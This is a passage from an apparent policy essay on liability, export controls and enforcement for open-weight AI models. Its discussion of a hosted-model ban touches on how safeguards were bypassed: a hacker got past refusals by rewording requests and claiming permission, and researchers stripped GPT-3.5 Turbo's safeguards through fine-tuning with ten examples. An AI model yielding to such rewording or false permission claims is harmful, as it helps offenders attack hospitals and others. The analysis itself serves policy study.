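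The hospital's biggest problem may be causation. The hospital would have to prove which model the man used, and the developer has no record of his use. Even then, the developer could reply that he would have used another model or written the emails himself. It might also blame the hospital for poor security.

The claim would be much stronger if the developer had released the model after its own testers warned that it could break into hospital networks unaided, that no other available model could do so, and that users could remove its safeguards in an afternoon. In that case, a court might well find that the developer had been careless and that the release made the attack possible.

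Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the claimant has to show that a defective product caused the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed over a death allegedly caused by the chatbot app Character.AI. However, the company ran the service itself, and the person who died had used it.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A defendant can't reduce its liability just because someone else's act contributed to the harm. A person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can count as its manufacturer, and this could apply to people who strip safeguards from models and republish them. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims may be able to sue its importer or representative instead.

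Even so, the hospital couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. An injured patient might have a case, but would still have to persuade a court that a model is defective because it followed a criminal's instructions. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption might cover a university, but probably not a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services.

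### Tornado Cash and liability for published code

Users of Tornado Cash hide where their cryptocurrency came from by paying fixed amounts into a shared pool and later withdrawing them to a new address. To withdraw, they provide a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Programs on the Ethereum blockchain run the pools. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main programs, so nobody could switch them off.

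The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. Six users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreign "property", and the judges reasoned that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs weren't property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

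The judges interpreted only one sanctions law and said Congress could update it. They didn't decide that people may publish any code they like or that developers are immune from prosecution. Released weights resemble the unchangeable programs because no one can withdraw them from everybody. But each copy is on a computer that someone owns, and the authorities can seize that computer.

Prosecutors also charged two of the developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. After a four-week trial in 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an illegal money transmitting business. The business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade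 sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry him on those, and the judge has set a date of 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). When she set the date in August 2026, she hadn't ruled on Storm's request to acquit him on all three charges.

Storm argues that prosecutors didn't prove criminal intent. DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial* suggests that the judge may have some sympathy for his side, because she had recently dismissed a lawsuit that traders brought against the creators of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, after losing money on scam tokens they found there. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that one prosecutor implied at the acquittal hearing in April 2026 that even people whose money mixed with criminal funds in Tornado Cash might be liable. The head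 of an advocacy group for decentralised finance complained afterwards that the government didn't understand the technology.

Storm is only partly comparable to the developer of an open-weight model. Prosecutors said he and his partners ran and paid for a website that made Tornado Cash easy to use, and profited from it while knowing that criminals were customers. A developer who only publishes weights has no continuing part in anyone's crime. Roman Sterlingov, who ran the bitcoin mixing service Bitcoin Fog, is a clearer example of an operator. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

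Other countries may be stricter. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, to five years and four months for money laundering. It rejected his argument that he had merely made a tool, and he appealed. A developer who travels or has offices abroad can therefore take only limited reassurance from the American cases.

### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

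In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child abuse images, or to possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so prosecutors won't have to argue about whether model weights count, as they might under the treaty offences on criminal tools.

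The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. A general image model doesn't qualify merely because an offender can misuse it. The government's factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is aimed at people who train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and who sometimes sell the results. Until it takes effect, having such a model remains legal in Britain, although making the images is already illegal.

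The offence would fill a gap by letting police charge a suspect who had a specialised model on his computer, even if he had deleted every image. It extends to British citizens and companies abroad, so in the Danish case police could also have pursued whoever trained the models the seller used, if that person was British or had acted in Britain.

A model hub isn't guilty if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the model once it knows. A person who supplied such a model has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Directors can be personally guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

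The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives practical advice on related offences, which cover tools that make fake nude images.

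The offence doesn't solve the problem of finding offenders. The factsheet mentions an anonymous webpage that linked to models made to imitate 128 named victims of abuse. Publishing that page would be a serious offence under the new law, but the publisher could be prosecuted only if police could identify and reach him.

### Why licences seldom bind criminals

A licence sets out what users may do with a model. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion forbids using it to exploit or harm children, and Meta's terms for Llama forbid illegal uses. Many other developers impose almost no restrictions. DeepSeek's R1 and the Alibaba model behind LAMEHUG were both released under a standard open-source licence that permits any use. The LAMEHUG attackers presumably broke several laws without breaching the model's licence.

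Even a strict licence gives the developer little power over a criminal, because the developer has to find the person, sue in a court that can hear the case and collect damages. A victim, such as a hospital, usually can't enforce the licence because it isn't a party to it. The developer might sue for copyright infringement instead, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights, since an automated process produces them.

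Licences have more effect on legitimate businesses, which care about lawsuits and investors, than on people who modify models anonymously, against whom even a licence that a court could enforce against a software company may be useless. Licences can also give a developer grounds to ask a model hub to delete a modified version.

### What download sites remove

Hubs remove models for reasons including copyright complaints, sexual content involving children and breaches of their own rules. Hugging Face could easily justify removing the model marketed for offensive hacking, but most "uncensored" models have no stated criminal aim.

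Payment companies can also pressure download sites into changing their rules. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. The news site 404 Media reported that users then copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

In the EU, a site that stores users' files generally isn't liable for illegal content until it learns of that content, and it must then act quickly. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues apply this rule to AI services that store users' images. They add that a site offering models made to generate abuse images might fall under Germany's newer offence of running a criminal trading platform, though courts haven't settled the offence's limits.

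A rule based on knowledge works well when a victim or police officer reports a particular model, but it gives hubs less reason to search for bad models themselves, because a hub that finds one has to deal with it. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) describes the same problem among employers, who may avoid looking for misconduct if finding it could make them liable. One remedy is to require reasonable checks and penalise only those who fail to make them. For a hub, these might include reading a model's description and comparing files with known abuse-image models, but could not include testing millions of models for every possible crime.

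### What cloud providers must know about customers

Banks have to check who their customers are, but many countries impose no such general duty on companies that rent out computing power. India, however, has required cloud and server companies since 2022 to record customers' verified names and contact details and keep them for at least five years, and China requires real-name registration for many online services.

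In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The reporting requirement would not have covered the extortionist, because he only ran a finished model, but the identity check might have caught him or forced him to use a false name.

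Sanctions create a more limited duty. An American company may not rent a server to a sanctioned person such as Khoroshev, the alleged LockBit leader, so it has a strong reason to screen customers. Governments can also sanction the provider, as the United States, Britain and Australia did in February 2025 with Zservers, a Russian hosting company they accused of supplying LockBit's affiliates.

Identity checks meet Kraakman's conditions better than most other duties, since cloud companies deal directly with customers and can shut down their machines. They are also less intrusive than inspecting what every customer runs, which would expose hospitals' and banks' private data to find a few criminals. But an offender can buy a stolen identity, use a reseller or choose a provider that doesn't check. Identity checks would mostly stop careless offenders and give police a better lead on the rest.

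### The case for and against wider liability

Supporters of liability can point out that large developers are easy to find, have money and make important decisions before release, such as which training data to use. A Danish police witness said that a model not trained on pornography couldn't produce it, so removing such material might prevent more harm than a filter that users can delete. A company that might have to pay victims has a stronger reason to remove the material, and victims would have someone to claim from when the offender is in a safe haven.

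One objection to liability is that it works poorly when a company can't control the person who causes the harm. Kraakman makes this point about employers who can't monitor their staff, but adds that liability may still be useful because employers who bear the cost of a risky activity do less of it. For open weights, that would mean fewer releases. This might be a good result for an unusually dangerous model. For most models it could go too far, because a developer who gives weights away receives little of the benefit to users but would pay for much of the harm.

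Laidlaw (2010) argues in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that traditional theories of gatekeeping concentrate on stopping misconduct and neglect the rights of the people whom gatekeepers control. A hub that fears prosecution will probably delete doubtful models, including some used for fiction or security research, and its users may have no effective way to object. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) sets the demanding test that gatekeeper liability, together with direct liability, should deter wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

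Wider liability could also favour large companies. Google or Meta can pay for lawyers, insurance and extensive testing, but a student who adapts a model for a minority language may stop publishing. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025) note that many developers around the world modify existing models, and that regulation can burden the small ones disproportionately. They suggest clarifying how negligence and similar law applies to these developers, but doubt that this would be enough. They expect that the original developers will also need legal duties to reduce the risks from later modification.

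The strongest arguments support narrow liability. People who adapt models for crime deserve punishment, and download sites that ignore a specific, well-founded warning are close to taking part in the crime. The law could reasonably require original developers to test a powerful model and fix serious, known dangers before they publish it. But holding them responsible for every later misuse would punish them for acts they can't see or stop.

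Even a well-designed rule would fail to reach many developers abroad. Several of the documented hacking cases involved DeepSeek or Alibaba models, and victims who win in a European or American court may struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company with few assets in Europe or the US. If liability led Western developers to stop publishing weights, offenders could download Chinese models instead, and victims would have fewer companies they could realistically sue.

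## Can governments stop weights from being released or spread?

Governments can delay or prevent some releases, but they can do little once many people have copies. The hospital's state can't order a Chinese company to keep a model private, just as it can't arrest a man who stays in a safe haven. But a developer is much easier to influence than a hidden criminal. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, have offices, investors and well-known founders. They also need chips, money and customers, often from abroad.

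A government's options depend on when it acts. Before a release, it can restrict the chips a developer trains on or forbid its own companies to publish the weights. At publication, it can pressure the hubs and cloud companies that make such a huge file easy to get and run. Once people have saved the file, the government can only make further copies harder to find and punish those who misuse them.

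### Why published weights escape American export controls

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A chokepoint is something that a company needs and a government can withhold, which is true of advanced chips but not of a file that anyone can copy.

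American law also exempts published weights. Export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone may obtain and pass on. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A company that might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have published them without one.

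The Trump administration abandoned the requirement in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes two Chinese legal scholars who think this gap lets Chinese models spread worldwide in a way that American regulators find hard to block.

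The American government has had more success with hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to the models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

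The order's legal basis was doubtful. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* notes that the weights of such models never leave the United States, because foreign customers can only use the models remotely. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. But the order worked immediately because a single company could turn the models off.

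### Would a ban work?

Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models, which has prompted a dispute over whether a ban could be enforced. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in Tech Policy Press that it could be. He wants the government to review the safety of every powerful model, open or closed, and ban the ones that fail, but he thinks banning all open models would be "a terrible idea".

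MacCarthy argues mainly that offenders would need a hub or a large cloud company, and that an American ban can reach both. He expects that people could still find a banned model, but only where they now buy stolen card details or illegal drugs, and that most companies and ordinary users would stay away. He compares the objection that only criminals would have such models to the one made against gun control. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people ignore the law.

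The AI journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, replies that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". He thinks a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers while criminals abroad still downloaded the file. Two articles on the national security site Just Security make related objections. According to one, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. According to the other, shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

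MacCarthy and Peng are both partly right, because they have different offenders in mind. MacCarthy overstates how much offenders need the large companies. Mistral released a model over BitTorrent, and the image models in the clearest criminal cases run on a home computer. But Peng's reply overlooks people who would give up if they couldn't find the model with a quick search, such as many customers of nudify sites. The users who moved Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face might also have had more difficulty if every mainstream hub had refused to host those models.

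A ban would work best against the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most criminals would have to rent that many chips, and the big cloud companies could refuse to run a model they recognised, though an obscure provider might still run it.

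A ban is much more useful before the weights have spread. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, so outsiders could try the model for about 11 days before anyone could download it. It announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would leave a similar gap. A well-prepared government agency could use that time to test a model and warn the hubs. But developers don't have to leave a gap, and they might stop leaving one if governments used it to block releases.

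Modified versions would also complicate a ban. Developers have published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang. If the United States banned a model with that many derivatives, someone would have to decide which ones were still dangerous.

A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

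The case for a ban is therefore strongest for a very large model with a serious and unusual danger that testers find before publication. Even then, a ban would mainly delay the danger, because another developer may publish something similar. Banning a small model that thousands of people have already saved would greatly burden honest users and barely hinder most criminals. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to the companies that provide access to models. Closer attention to those companies would help only with misuse of the copies they host.

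### What the United States has done

Most measures that affect open weights deal with national security or competition between countries, and reduce crime only as a side effect, if at all.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Limiting China's computing power |
| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | In force | Protecting government systems |
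| Wider American bans on government use of Chinese models | Proposed | Protecting government systems |
| American trade restrictions on DeepSeek and other firms | Considered, then put on hold | National security and competition |
| Chinese registration of certain technology exports | In force since 16 October | Oversight of technology leaving China |
| Chinese export ban on AI malware technology | Proposed | Preventing misuse and protecting national security |
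| Chinese limits on releasing the most advanced models | Under discussion | Security and keeping technology at home |
| European duties for models with systemic risk | In force | Safety, including misuse |

The United States has so far held back from using its best-known trade restriction, the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending American technology to a listed company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Uren thought some additions seemed certain. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government still hadn't listed any Chinese company over its open-weight models.

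Listing might not have stopped the releases anyway, because the list restricts what a company can buy but doesn't stop people from downloading the weights it releases. The United States listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for other reasons, and the company has published weights since then.

The November rule on overseas computing is more likely to affect releases. American controls already limited the chips China can import, so Chinese companies had been renting them in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips.

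BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. It isn't designed to catch criminals, and an extortionist who rented enough chips to run K3.1 Pro would be far below the licence threshold. That threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the output of 760 H100 chips, or 40 times as many as are needed to hold the model.

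The rule may still reduce or delay releases. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

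People in the industry made these predictions a week after the rule took effect, and Z.AI was already late for another reason. American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. According to Zhou, Anthropic says it has cut the reasoning that outsiders can extract from its models by 90–99%. Private companies protecting their products may therefore have delayed Chinese open-weight models as much as the government has. Developers can also adapt. On 23 November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

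A delay would mainly help against hacking, because it would give software companies and hospitals more time to fix flaws before attackers get a stronger model.

Other American measures restrict which models the government itself uses. A law passed in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Two proposals in Congress go further. One would stop federal agencies from buying AI models from certain foreign companies, or software built on those models. The other would require the Defense Department to bar models from ten named Chinese developers and any derivatives. Such rules may also discourage government contractors from using these models, but they wouldn't deter criminals, who don't depend on government contracts.

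The administration has a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of powerful models, but according to MacCarthy it apparently leaves out open weights, partly because of a lobbying campaign that Nvidia helped to lead. The exemption is odd because developers can't recall open-weight models.

### What China might restrict

China has far more power over Chinese releases than any foreign government does. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that Beijing can certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, so it must have judged the risks of the models released so far acceptable. He thinks it hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against security.

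Beijing has several reasons to support open weights. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. When Chinese companies publish their models, developers around the world help improve them, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run them. Free models also win goodwill and customers abroad. A Z.AI manager said the company had to release open models to enter the American market, because Americans wouldn't accept its hosted service.

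China may also worry less about misuse at home. Webster points out that people there must prove their identity to get online and use the main platforms, so officials probably trust that they can trace anyone who tries to organise against the government. Foreign police have no such system to help them find an offender in China. If Beijing sees the risk this way, much of the harm from Chinese models may fall on foreigners whose losses count for little in its decision.

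But support for limits is growing. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, has proposed three levels of control. Basic models would need only registration. More advanced ones would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers generally couldn't publish technology that bears directly on national security, or could do so only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of forbidden releases, including models whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Cheung and Wang stress that these proposals haven't become law.

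China's commerce ministry published a more concrete plan on 16 October. The plan would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malware with AI, and require exporters to get permission for AI tools that help find software flaws. The ministry warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" (ifeng, 2026) could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure.

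The draft has large exceptions for openly released models. Companies that open-source AI technology would get licences almost automatically, and technology that is already public would need none. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. The ban's effect would depend on whether officials decide that a general model that can write malware contains the forbidden technology. If they do, they could stop a company from publishing it. Otherwise, the ban would cover only specialised hacking tools, which few reputable companies give away.

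The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies have to register before they transfer ownership or let someone abroad use the technologies, and China's commerce ministry (2026) asks them to name the recipient and the intended use. A company could easily provide those details for a contract with one foreign customer, but not for a file that anyone may download.

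### The European Union's duties for open models

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Developers of open-source models are exempt from many of the Act's paperwork duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

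They must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there to keep documents and answer regulators. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

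Some influential models may fall below the threshold. A common way to estimate the calculations used in training is to multiply six by the number of weights the model uses at each step and by the number of pieces of text in its training data. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, the model on which it built R1, give 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is a third of the threshold.

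The rules also work poorly for downloaded models. A developer can't report incidents it never hears about, and an order to withdraw a model wouldn't affect copies people have already saved. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the Act formally covers foreign developers, but that a representative has no control over files people copy from one another.

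The think tank cites DeepSeek, whose app Italy banned within 72 hours in early 2025. People could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face, so closing the service didn't remove the model. The case doesn't show how well the AI Act works, because it was about privacy and came before the Act's duties for such models applied.

European regulators have more influence over companies that want European business. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe and could lose customers there if it ignored the European Commission. A small developer with no European sales could ignore a fine.

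CEPS wants the EU to impose legal duties on hubs, since most people get the weights there. One modest version would require a hub to check that the developer of a model with systemic risk has appointed a representative and completed its safety tests. This would be much less work for the hub than testing the model itself. The check wouldn't stop people from sharing the weights elsewhere, but it would make it harder for a developer to ignore the Act and still reach a large European audience.

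### Could the United States and China cooperate?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither step limits the release of weights. The two governments had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which shows that they can make narrow agreements on AI despite their rivalry.

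MacCarthy thinks cooperation can last if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical". He notes that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres. He also wants the United States to make safety reviews a condition of selling or offering any model there, so that China has a reason to cooperate. Chinese developers care about the American market. Moonshot and Alibaba have begun asking outside companies that run their models for a share of the revenue, and the United States could block those payments.

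An agreement not to publish certain models would be unusually easy to monitor, because anyone can see a public release. Agreeing on which models to include would be harder. American companies mostly keep their best models private, whereas Chinese companies use open releases to compete, so the same limit would put China at a greater disadvantage. The US government is also trying to restrict China's computing power, and the Chinese government may suspect that a proposed safety rule has the same aim.

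The two governments are most likely to agree about dangers that threaten both, such as a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. China has less reason to give up models that mainly help criminals defraud foreigners, and almost none to restrain the hackers who work for it. An agreement also wouldn't bind developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France.

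The incident channel may be more useful than it looks, because a prompt American warning about a serious incident might give Beijing time to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model with the same ability as the model involved. Webster reports that people in Silicon Valley think the best Chinese open models are about six months behind the American ones, and that Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter new dangers first.

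## Does weak enforcement change the case for releasing weights?

Weak enforcement makes preventing crimes more valuable, but it doesn't follow that developers should keep their weights private. Police can't arrest the man in the hospital case, whether he uses a downloaded model or a hosted one. The harm from a release depends on how many crimes a hosting company would have stopped, and on whether the people it turned away could have downloaded a similar model. For most models that harm is probably modest. The case for withholding weights is much stronger for a model that might help someone cause a disaster.

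### When prevention beats punishment

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general argument in the 1980s. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. The law can let people act and make them pay for any harm, which is liability, or it can set rules they must follow beforehand, which is regulation. A law journal published the paper in 1984. In it, the better choice depends on four things:

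- whether the authorities or the people taking the risk know more about it
- whether those people could pay for the harm
- how likely they are to face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, applied similar reasoning to criminal penalties. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, the best answer may be to fence off the reservoir.

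A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the mathematics. Suppose someone can spend an amount x on precautions, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause harm h, the socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h. But victims sue only with probability q, and he can't pay more than his assets, y. He therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and his assets. If q is less than 1 or his assets are smaller than the harm, he spends too little on precautions.

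The formula applies to developers as well as offenders. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets publishes a model that could contribute to a $10 billion disaster, and the victims would have a 10% chance of suing successfully. The developer would take precautions suited to a harm of $100 million (0.1 × $1 billion), a hundredth of the possible harm. In practice the chance may be lower still, because victims can rarely show which model an offender used.

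Regulation is also imperfect in this model because the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each activity is. It therefore sets one standard, which is too strict for the safest people and too lax for the most dangerous. A single rule about publishing weights would have the same problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times the size of others.

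Shavell found that a moderate safety standard combined with liability usually works better than either alone, except when lawsuits are so unlikely, or the defendant's assets so small, that liability adds nothing. Developers of open-weight models may be close to that exception.

He also argues that if the state can't tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish those who do than to stop everyone from carrying a gun. Downloading a model is similar, since most people who do it harm nobody.

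### From the offender to the model

Weak enforcement is not enough to get from Shavell's argument to a restriction on weights. One would also have to show that keeping weights private would stop a good share of offenders, who may have other ways to do the same harm, and that this would be worth the burden on honest users.

Offenders who use hosted models also escape arrest, as the hacker in Addis Ababa apparently has. But a hosting company can refuse requests and close accounts without police or a treaty. Blocking a crime matters more when the police are unlikely to catch the offender later, so to that extent weak enforcement counts against releasing weights.

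But hosting companies may not block much. The models that the Addis Ababa hacker used rarely refused his requests, and Uren points out that the hacker got past every refusal by rewording the request and insisting he had permission. Some companies also let customers train hosted models further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could at least inspect the examples or close the service afterwards.

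### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 offenders each attempt one crime with the help of AI. If they all use a hosted model and the company blocks 30% of them, 700 succeed. If they all use a downloaded model, all 1,000 succeed, so open weights in general add 300 crimes.

A single developer's decision matters much less. If it keeps its weights private, suppose 900 of the offenders download another model instead and succeed. The other 100 turn to a hosted model, which blocks 30 of them, so 970 crimes succeed in total. Publishing the weights adds the remaining 30:

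1,000 attempts × 10% with no other download × 30% blocked = 30 crimes

At $50,000 each, those crimes cost $1.5 million. If the release also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected cost rises by $1 million, to $2.5 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Added crimes | Cost of added crimes | Expected cost of disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
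| None | 30 | $1.5 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Hosting company blocks 1% | 1 | $50,000 | $1 million | $1.05 million |
| Hosting company blocks 60% | 60 | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Nobody has another download | 300 | $15 million | $1 million | $16 million |
| 990 offenders have another download | 3 | $150,000 | $1 million | $1.15 million |
| Police deter half of the 1,000 offenders | 15 | $750,000 | $1 million | $1.75 million |
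| Added chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 | 30 | $1.5 million | $10 million | $11.5 million |
| Added chance of disaster is 1 in a million | 30 | $1.5 million | $10,000 | $1.51 million |

In this example, better policing would halve the cost of ordinary crime, but it matters far more whether people could download another model instead. If nobody could, the release would add ten times as many crimes.

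The example leaves out the records a hosting company keeps. Suppose these records let police arrest two of the 70 offenders whom the hosted model failed to block, and each would otherwise have committed ten more crimes. Withholding the weights would then prevent another 20 crimes, saving $1 million. If the offenders all live in havens, the records lead to no arrests and that saving disappears. Weak enforcement therefore makes blocking more valuable but the loss of evidence less important.

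How well the downloaded model works also matters. If it were so much weaker that 30 of the last 100 offenders failed with it, the release would add no crimes, because a hosted model would also have stopped 30.

The disaster figure is harder to interpret. An expected cost of $1 million sounds smaller than the cost of the ordinary crimes, but it represents a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. No offender could pay $10 billion, and a prison sentence wouldn't bring back anyone who died. A government might reasonably spend much more than $1 million to avoid that risk. But nobody knows the actual probability, and the total depends heavily on it.

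There is at least good reason not to set the risk of a major attack using AI to zero. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), leading developers and government testers now consider a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI a credible concern.

The table also leaves out the benefits of release. If the published model helped defenders prevent 50 crimes of the same size, it would offset the whole $2.5 million.

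### Marginal risk

Researchers call the added harm in the example marginal risk, meaning the harm a release causes beyond what offenders could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes assessing it by asking how serious a threat already was without open models, how well existing defences cope with it, how much the models add to it and how easily defenders could respond.

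The answer depends on the crime. Scammers can already write emails themselves or use a hosted model, so another open-weight model probably adds little to what they can do. Mainstream hosted services try hard to avoid producing sexual images of children, so a downloadable image model that can make them may make that crime much easier to commit.

The same year, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks in case that changed. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly judged that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but warned that this might not hold for later models.

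These judgements are partly out of date. Kapoor and NTIA wrote theirs before DeepSeek released R1, and all three came before the attack on Taiwan's government. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

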